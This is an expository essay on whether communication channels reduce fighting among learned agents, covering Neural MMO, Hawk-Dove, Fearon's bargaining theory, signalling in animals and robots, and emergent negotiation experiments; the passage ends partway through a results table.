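# Communication, negotiation and fighting among learned agents

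## Fighting among learned agents and the channels they could be given

Learned agents are programs whose behaviour comes from training or simulated evolution rather than hand-written rules. Researchers often put them in simulated worlds where food or points are scarce and agents can attack each other, and the agents often end up fighting. In most of these worlds opponents have no channel, meaning no way to send each other messages, offers or commitments. Silent combat like this does not show whether the agents would have fought less if they could have talked or made a deal.

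*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) is a well-documented example. Its world is modelled on massively multiplayer online games, where many people share one persistent map. The players are neural networks, and their first task was to stay alive.

### How Neural MMO works

Each agent sees the terrain in a square of 15 by 15 tiles around itself and, for every other agent in the square, details such as position, health, food, water and the damage that agent last took. On each tick, or time step, it makes one move and one attack. An agent starts with 10 health, 32 food and 32 water. It uses one food and one water per tick, and it loses health when either reaches zero. Water is unlimited, but a food tile, once eaten, has a 2.5 per cent chance per tick of growing back, so agents compete for food.

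Agents can attack in three ways. A melee attack does 10 damage to an adjacent agent, enough to kill a healthy one. A ranged attack does 2 damage from up to two tiles away. A mage attack does 1 damage from up to three tiles away and freezes the target for two ticks, which gives the attacker time to close in or escape. Each point of damage also transfers one unit of food and one of water from the target to the attacker. Suarez and colleagues added this transfer as an incentive to fight.

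The agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent's network turns what the agent observes into a choice of action, and at first the choices are close to random. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In the 2019 version, an agent received a reward of 1 for every tick it stayed alive. Each tick of delay reduced the weight of a future reward by 1 per cent, so a reward a hundred ticks away counted for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

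The agents are "self-interested" only in the sense that nothing in that sum refers to other agents. If killing a neighbour adds ten ticks to an agent's life, training makes killing more likely, and the ticks the neighbour lost are not counted in the killer's reward. Groups of up to 16 agents shared one network, but that does not make them altruists, because the victim's lost reward counts against the victim's own moves and not against the attack.

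*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) described the next major version, which changed the reward to −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. Agents' lifetimes rose as they learned to forage, then fell as they learned to fight. On the smaller maps, trained agents that could only forage lived 132 ticks on average, while those that could also fight lived 52 ticks and killed one other agent each. On the larger maps, the average lifetimes were 356 and 57 ticks, respectively.

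That comparison shows how many ticks of life a population can lose to fighting. It can't show that a channel would have prevented any of that loss, because the longer-lived agents had no way to attack.

### What later versions added

In one of the 2021 experiments, teams of four agents shared their rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until Suarez and colleagues disabled attacks between teammates and gave agents extra reward for attacking others. The agents then learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs.

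The 2022 competition described in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) went further, with 16 teams of eight agents, equipment and a global market. After tick 240, a damaging fog closes in from the edges and pushes the survivors together. Agents can list items on the market at prices they choose, and any other agent, including an opponent, can buy them.

*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) presented a rewrite of Neural MMO that added assignable tasks. A researcher can now reward an agent for meeting nearly any condition in the game, from drinking water to defeating another player. The sample tasks in Neural MMO's *Game Wiki* include eliminating the team that starts to one's right. If a researcher sets no task, the default reward is still −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, according to Neural MMO's programming reference.

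These choices strongly affect how much agents fight. One of the two winning entries in the 2023 competition rewarded its agents for inflicting damage. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that the other winning team discouraged damage to other players so that its agents would live longer, but this did not significantly improve its results.

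### Whether the agents can send messages

In the 2019 and 2021 versions, agents can only move and attack, so they have no action for sending messages to each other.

The 2022 version has a message action that lets an agent display one token, a number from a fixed set, on each tick. Liu and colleagues give 128 possible values, while AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge Tutorial* shows 170, which is also the number of item types and levels in the game. The match is probably deliberate, since the tutorial describes the token as a way for agents to show others which items they need.

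Any agent in sight, friend or enemy, can probably see the token, though the tutorial contains no explicit rule. Its table of observations includes a "Comm" value for each visible entity, including other players as well as teammates, and does not restrict the value to one's own team. Version 2.0 keeps the action, with 50 tokens by default. Neural MMO's wiki does not specify who receives them, and the list of game mechanisms in the 2.0 paper does not include messaging.

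Neural MMO had no communication channel at first. By 2022 it had a very narrow one that opponents could apparently use, though there is little sign that they did. One of the two winners in 2023 removed the message from its agents' observations, along with other features it considered useless. This is weak evidence about communication in general, because the entrant reported no test of the message alone, and the scoring rewarded individual tasks, which gave agents little reason to send anything informative. Neither competition was designed to compare fighting with and without the channel.

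### When a fight is a waste

The wiki gives an example of combat. An agent with 100 health and poor equipment attacks a better-armoured one with 75. They hit each other for two ticks, which leaves the attacker with 46 health. The defender runs, takes more hits, drinks a potion and keeps running until the attacker gives up. The attacker has lost more than half its health, the defender has used up a potion, and neither has gained anything except a few points of combat experience.

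Evolutionary biologists model such encounters with a simple game called Hawk-Dove. Two agents meet over a resource worth V = 100, and each chooses to play Hawk or Dove. Two Doves split the resource. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing C = 200, so a fight is worth (100 − 200)/2 = −50 to each on average.

| Payoff to an agent | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
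|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Hawk | −50 | 100 |
| Agent plays Dove | 0 | 50 |

Suppose agents play Hawk with probability p. Hawk then earns −50p + 100(1 − p) on average, and Dove earns 50(1 − p). The two are equal when p = V/C = 0.5. Dove earns more when Hawks are more common than that, and Hawk earns more when they are rarer, so self-interested adjustment pulls the population back to one half. At that point, a quarter of all encounters (0.5 × 0.5) are fights between two Hawks, and the mean payoff is 25, compared with 50 if fights never happened.

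Half of the available value is lost even though no agent has made a mistake. An agent surrounded by Doves does better by switching to Hawk, because it then gets 100 instead of 50. All agents would do better on average if everyone played Dove, but that outcome is not stable by itself.

A costly conflict is a fight that leaves the parties with less in total than some available settlement would have. In the Hawk-Dove game, the winner of a fight gains 100 and the loser loses 200, for a total of −100. Splitting the resource would have given them a total of 100, so the fight is costly even though the winner came out ahead. The game includes this settlement by construction, so the claim that one nearly always exists needs separate support.

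Experiments also need to measure the rate of fighting separately from the damage it does, because measuring only one can miss changes in the other. If C rises to 1,000, agents play Hawk only a tenth of the time, one meeting in a hundred is a fight, and the mean payoff increases to 45. More damaging weapons lead to fewer fights and, in this model, smaller total losses. If C falls below V, Hawk is always the better choice and every meeting is a fight.

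Hawk-Dove is a mixed-motive game, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want the resource, and both do better if they avoid the fight. In a constant-sum game, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two chess players have no shared loss to avoid by negotiating, so a channel between them could not make both better off.

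Whether simulated combat is constant-sum depends on the scoring. Survival points in the 2022 Neural MMO competition were constant-sum, with 10 for the team that lasted longest, 6 for the next and so on, for a total of 32 in every match. Two teams could still have gained from a truce with each other, but only at the expense of the other fourteen. Each kill added another half point, so a match with many kills produced more points overall than a peaceful one. Fighting in such a match is therefore not good evidence that learned agents are bad at making peace. The entrant realikun pursued kills while most rivals played cautiously, and Liu and colleagues credit that aggression for its first place in every track.

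### Four kinds of channel

"Letting agents communicate" covers several quite different changes to a game.

Cheap talk is the smallest change. It adds a round of messages before the Hawk-Dove choice, and these messages bind no one and cannot be checked. Neural MMO's token is an example. Sending messages leaves every payoff unchanged, so cheap talk can only work by changing what each agent expects the other to do. That might still be enough. If messages settled that one agent would play Hawk and the other Dove, neither would gain by switching, because the Hawk's payoff would drop from 100 to 50 and the Dove's from 0 to −50. But both agents would rather be the Hawk, and either can announce that it will play Hawk.

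An unfakeable signal, which only an agent with the advertised property can send, adds to what the other side knows. If one side is certain to win and can prove it, the other should give way, because it would get −200 from fighting and 0 from giving way. Neural MMO supplies some of this knowledge without any message, because agents can see one another's health and, by the 2022 version, one another's skill levels. This helps weaker agents decide when to run, but it also helps stronger ones choose whom to chase, so it doesn't end the fighting. The 2021 platform came with a hand-written combat program that attacked agents it judged weaker and fled from stronger ones. Among copies of itself, it still killed 0.69 other agents per life.

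Offers and trade let agents transfer goods to one another. A stronger agent might take 70 of the resource and leave 30, or a weaker one might pay to be left alone. If the payment and the thing it buys do not change hands together, the paid agent can break the deal. Neural MMO's market swaps gold and items in one step, but it does not let agents sell a promise not to attack. Version 2.0 also lets an agent give gold to another on the same tile, but the recipient can still attack afterwards. Both winners of the 2023 competition disabled giving, one because teamwork did not count and the other because gifts were rarely worthwhile.

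Binding agreements are the strongest channel, because the environment enforces them by restricting actions or by transferring or deducting reward. Suppose two agents sign a promise to play Dove, with a fine F for breaking it. Against a Dove, cheating now earns 100 − F and keeping the promise earns 50, so any fine above 50 makes keeping it the better choice. Against a Hawk, Dove was already the better reply. With such a fine, both agents play Dove and earn 50 each, twice their previous average. Neural MMO's published rules don't give opponents a way to make binding agreements. The ban on attacking teammates in the 2021 experiments had a similar effect, but the researchers imposed it and the agents could not refuse it.

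The first question is whether giving opponents a channel makes them fight less often. The cleanest test is to train agents in the same world with and without the channel and count the fights. The answer may well differ between a token and an enforced contract. Counting messages, trades or cooperative acts is easier, but agents can do more of all three and fight just as often.

The second question is what fights without a channel can show about agents that can negotiate. A world like the early Neural MMO shows what self-interested training produces when attacking is advantageous and no deal is possible. No agent in it turns down a settlement, because none is ever available. Suárez and colleagues themselves describe the game's combat as an abstraction meant to make behaviour easy to interpret, not as a model of real violence.

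## The view that talking prevents fights

People who expect communication to reduce fighting reason that if a fight destroys something of value, some division of the prize would have left both sides better off. The two sides fought because they failed to find that division or to agree on it, and talking is the obvious way to look for it. The best-known version of this argument comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when both would gain by avoiding the losses. He treated states simply as decision-makers with payoffs and probabilities, so the argument applies equally well to two programs fighting over food.

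### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 15 whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A prefers any share above 45 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 25, which leaves A less than 75. Both do better than by fighting if they agree on a split that gives A between 45 and 75.

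This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width of 30 is the sum of the two costs, because the parties can share what they save by not fighting. Greater strength shifts the range but does not close it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, for example, the range runs from 65 to 95. Fearon writes the range as p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub> for a prize worth 1, where p is the probability that A wins and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs.

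The result needs three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that A wins, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. Agents trained to maximise their average reward meet this condition, at least when the prize is counted in reward. Third, the prize is divisible. The early Neural MMO fits this assumption badly, since one agent eats a whole food tile and cannot hand any of it over.

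Fearon thinks indivisible prizes are less of an obstacle than they seem, because parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize 60 per cent of the time is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. It has the same odds as the fight but leaves each side 15 better off than fighting would.

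### Why rational parties still fight

If a deal better than fighting nearly always exists, something must keep the parties from reaching it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or the parties may be unable to commit to a deal.

Two sides may fight because each has private information about strength. Suppose A believes it would win 80 per cent of the time, while B believes that B would win 60 per cent of the time. A will accept no less than 65 and B no less than 45, which adds up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. If the estimates differ because each side knows something the other does not, sharing that information would bring the estimates together and make an acceptable division possible again. Talking could prevent this fight, provided that each side believed the other. It would help less if two learned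 agents had different estimates because one of them was badly trained.

Each side has trouble believing the other, because both want a good deal as well as peace. In a variant of the earlier example, A still has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 15, but B's cost is either 5 or 35, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. A low-cost B can expect 35 from fighting, so it accepts demands up to 65, while a high-cost B can expect only 5 and accepts demands up to 95. A is certain to get 65 if it demands 65, but it averages 70 if it demands 95, because it then has an even chance of getting 95 or a fight worth 45. So A demands 95, and half of these disputes end in a fight.

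If B can make an announcement first, it claims that its cost is 5, whatever its true cost, because it prefers the lower demand. A therefore learns nothing and demands 95 as before. Fearon proves more generally that, in his model, free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war unless A chooses randomly among demands. He gives July 1914 as an example. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change German leaders' minds. Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

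That result weakens the case for citing Fearon in favour of talking, but it covers only one kind of bargaining, in which one side makes an announcement and the other makes a single demand. Fearon also cites work in economics in which cheap talk affects the outcome by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously. Parties that meet repeatedly can also build reputations. An announcement is easier to believe if it has a downside that a party unwilling to fight might not accept, but some announcements of this kind, such as mobilising troops, make war more likely.

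Whether the two sides fight also depends on the bargaining procedure. In the example, a fixed split of 55 for A and 45 for B would leave A and both kinds of B better off than fighting. Fights happen because A can gamble on getting 95 instead. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, finds that a mediator can guarantee peace only if the prize is big enough to satisfy the strongest possible version of each side at once. Here those versions expect 45 and 35 from fighting, a total of 80, so a prize of 100 is enough. A mediator's offer could therefore prevent fights that B's announcements could not. But A averages 70 from its ultimatum, so it would not voluntarily accept 55.

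Commitment problems are different because they remain even when both sides know everything. Fearon illustrates them with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose, in the original example, that A wins 80 per cent of the time if it attacks first, and B wins 60 per cent of the time if B does. Peace must now give each side at least as much as a surprise attack would, so A needs 65 and B needs 45, which together are again more than the prize. Promises do not help when a side gains by breaking them. The first Neural MMO had a similar problem, since a single melee hit could kill a healthy agent. Those who think only enforceable agreements stop fights build their case on commitment problems.

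Talking is most likely to prevent a fight when neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent but each would attack if it expected an attack. Both sides then want peace and only need to be reassured about each other's plans. Fearon thinks communication would easily solve this problem, and doubts that two states would ever fight if this were their only problem.

### Ending Hawk-Dove fights with random bits

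In Hawk-Dove, each agent wants to be the one that plays Hawk, so their interests match less closely. Cheap talk can still end the fighting, and the agents do not have to be honest.

The agents are called Left and Right, according to where they stand. Each sends the other a random bit, 0 or 1, at the same moment. If the bits match, Left plays Hawk and Right plays Dove. If they differ, Right plays Hawk and Left plays Dove.

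Once the bits have assigned the roles, an agent in either role that disobeys while the other obeys gets 50 less than it would by obeying, so neither gains by switching. Left cannot rig the draw either, because a random bit from Right will match Left's half the time, whatever Left sends. There are no fights, and each agent gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half, which raises the mean payoff from 25 to 50.

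Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. The bits don't describe anything, so neither player can lie with them. The players must send their bits simultaneously, because if Right saw Left's bit first, Right could always choose the bit that made it the Hawk. There would still be no fights, but Left would get 0 every time, less than the 25 it averaged without messages.

The agents must also agree on which of them is Left. If they can do that, they could avoid fights without sending any messages, by always letting Left win. The bits add an equal chance of winning for both sides. Biologists have modelled similar conventions, in which an intruder withdraws simply because another animal got there first. According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), an early experiment with butterflies seemed to confirm the idea, but later observations did not.

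Agents that cannot tell Left from Right could play rock-paper-scissors with their messages. The winner plays Hawk, the loser plays Dove, and after a tie they play ordinary Hawk-Dove. One round raises the mean payoff to about 42 and cuts fights from 25 to about 8 per cent of encounters, and replaying ties improves both figures. The method needs at least three possible messages, because with only two, one would beat the other and both agents would always send it. Neural MMO's token has more than three values.

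All of this assumes that the agents are about equally strong. An agent yields when told to because its average payoff from fighting a Hawk would be −50. An agent that wins two thirds of its fights breaks even by fighting (2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 200 = 0), and one that wins more often should fight even when the draw goes against it.

### Free signals of strength

When agents are unequal, a useful message would show which one is stronger. Some animals have signals of strength that are hard to fake. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* (Zhang, 2018) describes how red deer stags take turns roaring at each other, which settles about half of their disputes without a fight. A stag in poor condition cannot roar quickly for long, and the sound also reflects body weight.

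Many biologists thought that signals without such a cost would fail, because weak animals would claim to be strong and their rivals would stop listening. Magnus Enquist argued in 1985 that free signals could work. In his model, each animal is strong or weak and sends one of two signals, which both kinds can send equally easily. Zhang sets out the honest strategy:

- A strong animal signals "strong". If its opponent does the same, it attacks. If its opponent signals "weak", it repeats its signal and attacks unless the opponent withdraws.
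- A weak animal signals "weak". It gives up if its opponent signals "strong" and attacks if its opponent signals "weak".

A weak animal that bluffs will scare off weak opponents, but strong opponents will attack it. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble states that honesty is stable if 0.5v − c > v − d, where v is the value of the resource, c is the cost of a fight between equals, and d is the cost to a weak animal of an attack by a strong one. With v = 100, c = 20 and d = 100, the condition holds, since the left side is 30 and the right side is 0. The table shows what a weak animal gets if all the others are honest.

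| Weak animal's signal | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" (honest) | 0.5v − c = 30 | 0 |
| "Strong" (bluff) | v = 100 | −d = −100 |

If weak and strong opponents are equally common, honesty earns 15 on average and bluffing earns 0. If d falls to 50, bluffing earns 25, so the honest system breaks down. The risk of a beating keeps the signal honest, even though sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

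The proportion of strong animals matters just as much. If only one opponent in ten is strong, a bluffer rarely gets caught, so by the same calculation d must exceed 630 instead of 70. Even when the system works, it prevents only fights between a strong animal and a weak one. Two strong animals still fight, as do two weak ones, and these pairings make up half of all encounters when strong and weak animals are equally common.

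Caryl criticised Enquist's method in 1987 and argued that reexamining this model leads to the opposite conclusion. Noble interprets the objection as saying that the model omits important details of how animals fight, and adds a simulation that also failed to support Enquist. Escape could matter, for example. If a bluffer can run away after the first blow, d may be small, and with these values of v and c, bluffing is advantageous whenever d is below 70. Evidence from animals is mixed. Leimar and McNamara report that more motivated animals tend to use stronger threats, as Enquist's argument would suggest, but that much of the animals' behaviour in these contests does not match the models in detail.

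### Agents and robots that signal

*Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (Shibata, 2017) describes a 1999 experiment in which agents learned for themselves how to use signals to avoid collisions. Each episode placed four of eight agents at random at the entrances to four paths. The agents exchanged binary signals three times, and then each chose one of two directions. Neighbours that made the same choice collided, and both received a penalty. Each agent that got through received an individual reward.

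Nobody told the agents what the signals should mean. A reward made an agent's recent signals and final choice more likely, and a penalty made them less likely. After training, every combination of four agents got through without a collision. Some agents hardly ever changed their signal, while others gave way as soon as there was a conflict.

Shibata reports no comparison with agents that could not signal, but the signals were probably essential, because they are the only inputs that Shibata describes. Without them, agents would have had to choose blindly. If each of eight agents always made the same choice, at least four would share a choice, and those four would collide whenever they met. The experiment is good evidence that reward alone can teach agents to coordinate through a channel, but much weaker evidence about fighting. The agents could not attack each other, and an agent lost nothing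 by giving way, since neither direction was worth more.

Roboticists have borrowed the idea of threat displays more directly. Zuluaga (2005), in *Rage Amongst the Machines*, worked with teams of robots that carried loads around an office-like building and blocked one another in corridors and doorways. When two robots met, each chose a level of aggression, and the less aggressive one gave way. Earlier research had found that such contests helped the team carry more, but no method of choosing the level had done better than choosing at random. A random level works much like the exchange of bits, since it settles which robot yields without regard to which one deserves to pass. Zuluaga did better in some settings by basing a robot's aggression on the effort it had already put into its task or into getting through the narrow space.

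Displays can also take a long time. In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell had two real robots meet in a passage wide enough for one. Each backed up and then drove forward until they bumped again. The robot that had come further backed up less, so it tended to push the other out. When they met near the middle of a long passage, this was slow and sometimes the wrong robot won. A fixed rule about which robot gives way could then work better, although in some simulated cases it kept the lower-ranked robot from making any progress.

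In both projects, people wrote the signals and the rules for responding to them. Zuluaga measured the loads delivered, not damage from fighting. Mitra and Shell counted collisions, but the collisions were part of the display. The robots also shared a goal and had no reason to bluff, so these results show that displays can settle who goes first when honesty is guaranteed.

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) offers the most direct comparison of play with and without messages. Its algorithm, S#, learns from its rewards which of several ready-made strategies to follow in a repeated game. S# can also send messages such as threats or praise at the start of each round, and it takes its partner's proposed plans into account. In the final study, 66 volunteers played with one another and with S# in three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, which has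 the same structure as Hawk-Dove.

Allowing cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. But Crandall and colleagues did not measure fighting, and a round of Chicken without mutual cooperation may be a clash or may end with one player yielding to the other. Fighting and mutual cooperation can also fall together. Exchanging random bits removes all fights from Hawk-Dove, but it also cuts the share of encounters in which both agents play Dove from 25 per cent to zero.

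S# also learned only part of its behavior, namely which strategy to follow. It took its messages from a fixed list that its designers had written, and the people it played with had to use the same list. Because S# based its messages on what it planned to do, it usually kept its word, while a sizeable share of the human players broke some of their promises. The designers had built in that honesty, so the study does not show whether an agent trained only on its own reward would learn to be honest or to believe its partner.

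## The view that selfish agents learn to ignore talk

An agent trained only on its own reward will be honest only when honesty brings more reward than lying. In a contest over food, honesty often brings less, because a threat that scares off a rival wins the food even if the agent never meant to fight. Sceptics conclude that selfish agents will bluff and that their opponents will learn to ignore them. Giving the agents a free communication channel would then not change how much they fight.

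### The bluffing argument

The best-known version comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The animal that stays longer takes the prize, and both lose time and energy until the contest ends. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each animal loses 1 per minute. No fixed staying time is stable, because some other choice always does better against it. The stable strategy is to pick a staying time at random, with an average of 100 minutes and short stays more likely than long ones. On average, two animals that do this lose a combined 100, which equals the value of the prize, so neither gains anything.

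The animals could avoid the waste if each announced at the start how long it would stay, and the one that announced the shorter time then gave up immediately. But Maynard Smith pointed out that the only rational announcement would be "that one will go on for ever". Every animal would make it, so a rival would learn nothing from it.

He also argued that announcing would not help even if animals could not lie. An animal that truthfully announces 60 minutes loses to any rival that waits until minute 61. An announcement of 150 minutes gains nothing on average against rivals that ignore it. This part of the argument is weaker, because a rival that ignores a genuine commitment to 150 minutes loses about 55 on average and would do better to leave at once. The point about free announcements does not depend on it.

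Threats can fail in the same way when the contestants are able to fight. Take the payoffs of Hawk-Dove, but let one agent threaten first, after which the other leaves or stands its ground. A listener that leaves gets 0, and the threatener gets 100. A listener that stands its ground against a genuine threat ends up in a fight worth −50 on average. If the threat was a bluff, the bluffer runs and the listener gets 100. Talk then breaks down in four steps:

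1. At first only agents that mean to fight make threats, so listeners do best to leave.
2. Agents that would run from a fight start making threats too. They gain 100 whenever a listener leaves and lose nothing when it stays, so training or natural selection favours bluffing.
3. Once more than a third of threats are bluffs, listeners earn more by standing their ground. At exactly a third, standing firm is worth 1/3 × 100 − 2/3 × 50 = 0, the same as leaving.
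4. Listeners stop responding to threats. Bluffing no longer gains anything, but it costs nothing either, so bluffers have no reason to stop.

Step 2 assumes that a failed bluff does the bluffer no harm. In Enquist's model, a bluffer risks a beating, which can keep bluffs rare enough for threats to work. The argument also doesn't apply to the exchange of random bits.

Studies of animals give the argument partial support. Maynard Smith cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end of the fight. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) describes Caryl's 1979 analysis of threat displays in birds, which found that few displays led to an attack more than half the time. Later critics pointed out that the displays do predict attacks, though not very well. Some animals also respond to threats that their opponents could not carry out. A mantis shrimp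 that has just moulted is too soft to fight, yet its threat display can drive off an intruder that would have beaten it.

### The babbling equilibrium

In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. This is stable because a sender gains nothing by becoming informative while nobody listens, and a receiver gains nothing by listening to uninformative messages. Any stable outcome of a game without communication therefore remains stable when researchers add a channel for messages that don't directly affect payoffs, even if that outcome involves a lot of fighting.

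Babbling can be an equilibrium even when agents want exactly the same thing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two agents. One sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely. The other has to choose the matching action, and both earn 1 if it does. Without messages, the second agent guesses, and each earns 0.5 on average. If the first sends one symbol for A and another for B, and the second acts on them, each earns 1. But babbling, which earns each 0.5 on average, is still an equilibrium.

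Agents that learn separately tend to start out close to a state in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. An untrained sender picks its symbols at random, so the receiver can learn nothing from them. An untrained receiver acts at random, so the sender's expected reward is the same whatever it sends. The 2024 paper *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* describes how each agent is trying to learn from a partner whose behavior looks random.

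Sometimes early training pushes agents towards babbling. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives an example in which a sender is told one of two equally likely facts and then takes an action worth 4, 3 or 0. A receiver sees the action and guesses the fact. Suppose a correct guess adds 10 to the pair's total. While the receiver still guesses at random, the action worth 4 is best for the sender in both cases, so it learns to take that action every time. The action then reveals nothing, the receiver has no reason to attend to it, and the pair averages 9. They would have averaged 13.5 if the sender had used the action worth 4 for one fact and the action worth 3 for the other. Signalling means sometimes taking an action worth 1 less, so this is not quite cheap talk, but the agents get stuck for the same reason.

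Researchers can make babbling less likely by adding incentives to communicate during training. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this in a treasure hunt where one agent could find the treasure but never reach it, and the other could reach it but lost reward by having to search for it. An incentive to send informative messages led to a useful code in 84 per cent of runs, and an incentive to respond to messages did so in 64 per cent. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) found that even a selfish sender can keep passing on a lot of information as it learns, though the receiver has different interests, provided that the receiver always responds optimally.

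So selfish agents may fail to communicate because they haven't found a code, rather than because their interests conflict. Cooperative agents can also fail to find one. To tell the two causes apart, an experiment needs to train cooperative agents in the same game.

### Evolved fighters that could watch each other

Noble's 1998 simulation is the most direct test of whether selfish agents can use signals to avoid fights, because it counts fights with and without information about the opponent. Two agents contest a resource worth 100. Each starts in the middle of a scale that runs from fleeing to attacking and needs at least four time steps to reach either end, so its movements give some warning of what it may do. Biologists have suggested that many animal signals evolved from movements like these, such as a dog baring its teeth before it bites.

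For each contest, the program draws a new strength between 5 and 15 for each agent. While an agent attacks, its opponent loses energy equal to the attacker's strength on each step. Moving towards attack also uses a little energy, about 1 unit per step at the point where an attack begins, while backing away uses none. An agent wins if its opponent flees or loses more than 200 units of energy. If neither has won after 50 steps, neither gets the resource.

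A network of five artificial neurons controls each agent. In every generation, a population of 100 agents played 500 contests. The program then discarded agents with below-average scores and bred from the rest, favouring the highest scorers. This went on for 5,000 generations under each of three conditions:

- Blind agents knew their own strength and position but nothing about the opponent.
- Watching agents could also see the opponent's position, so they could have evolved threats and responses to them.
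- Informed agents received the opponent's true strength, which is equivalent to an unfakeable signal.

Noble ran each condition ten times with strengths spread evenly from 5 to 15, and ten more times with only weak agents (5) and strong ones (15). His results come from the last 1,000 generations of each run.

With evenly spread strengths, 24.5 per cent of contests between watching agents ended in an all-out fight. The proportion for blind agents was not significantly different, so the fact that watching agents avoided most fights does not show that they had learned to signal. Watching agents also did not save their fights for close contests. The two strengths differed by less than 2 in 41 per cent of their fights, compared with the 36 per cent expected from random pairing alone, and fights between blind agents were just as likely to be close.

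Informed agents rarely fought. The average score would have been 50 if the weaker agent had always left at once. When strengths were evenly spread, informed agents scored close to 60 per cent of that. Watching agents had a negative average score, so they lost more through fighting and displaying than they gained from the resource.

Stronger agents tended to be more aggressive, so an opponent's movements contained some information about its strength, but agents that could watch those movements hardly used it. By the fourth step, the opponent's strength accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the watching agents' positions. Bluffing is a likely reason, since the weakest agents opened with an aggressive move about a third of the time in a typical run. Weaker agents won more often when agents could watch each other than in the informed condition, but they won nearly as often among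 blind agents, who could not have fallen for a bluff.

Blind agents could avoid fights because they knew their own strength, and a weak agent can flee early without knowing anything about its opponent. The rate of 24.5 per cent is also close to the 25 per cent of encounters that end in fights in ordinary Hawk-Dove with the same prize and loss. That may be a coincidence, since Noble's agents differ in strength and his winners get hurt too.

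The result is good evidence that selfish agents can see each other's threatening movements for thousands of generations without fighting less. It is weaker evidence about messages, because a movement towards attack uses energy and brings the agent closer to attacking, whereas sending a token like Neural MMO's does neither. The informed agents show that the small networks could use information about an opponent, but these agents received it as a single reliable number, which is easier to use than a series of movements. With ten runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a small reduction in fighting.

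Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, asked more generally when signals evolve. In his basic model, one agent knows whether some state is high or low, such as whether food is nearby, and can send a signal. The other can give up some payoff to respond. If the state is high, the response also changes both agents' payoffs, and Noble varied whether this change helped both agents or helped one and harmed the other. Signalling evolved only when it was in both agents' interests.

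The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted that opponents would develop more and more costly signals as receivers became harder to persuade. This escalation never began in the basic model, where signallers either did not communicate or used the two least costly signals available. In a more complex simulation, signals became less costly as the agents' interests became more clearly aligned.

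This helps explain why the watching agents did not learn to signal, but it doesn't rule out useful threats. In the threat game above, a listener that leaves gets 0 instead of −50 if the threat is genuine, which benefits both agents, but gives up 100 if the threat is a bluff. Whether communication is in both agents' interests therefore depends on how common bluffs are, which is what the two sides disagree about.

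### Negotiating over fruit

Later experiments with larger neural networks gave agents separate channels for messages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value from 0 to 10 for each type of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. The limit varied randomly between 4 and 10 turns, so neither agent could wait for a known last turn to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

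The agents had up to two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the division the other had proposed, which became binding if accepted. The other channel carried strings of up to six symbols from a set of 11. The symbols were cheap talk and had no meaning at the start. When only the symbol channel was open, an agent could not see the division it was accepting, so it had to rely on the symbols.

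Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents, whose reward was the value of their own items only, and prosocial agents, whose reward was the sum of both agents' values. The table shows the share of the best possible joint reward that each kind of pair achieved, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
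| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

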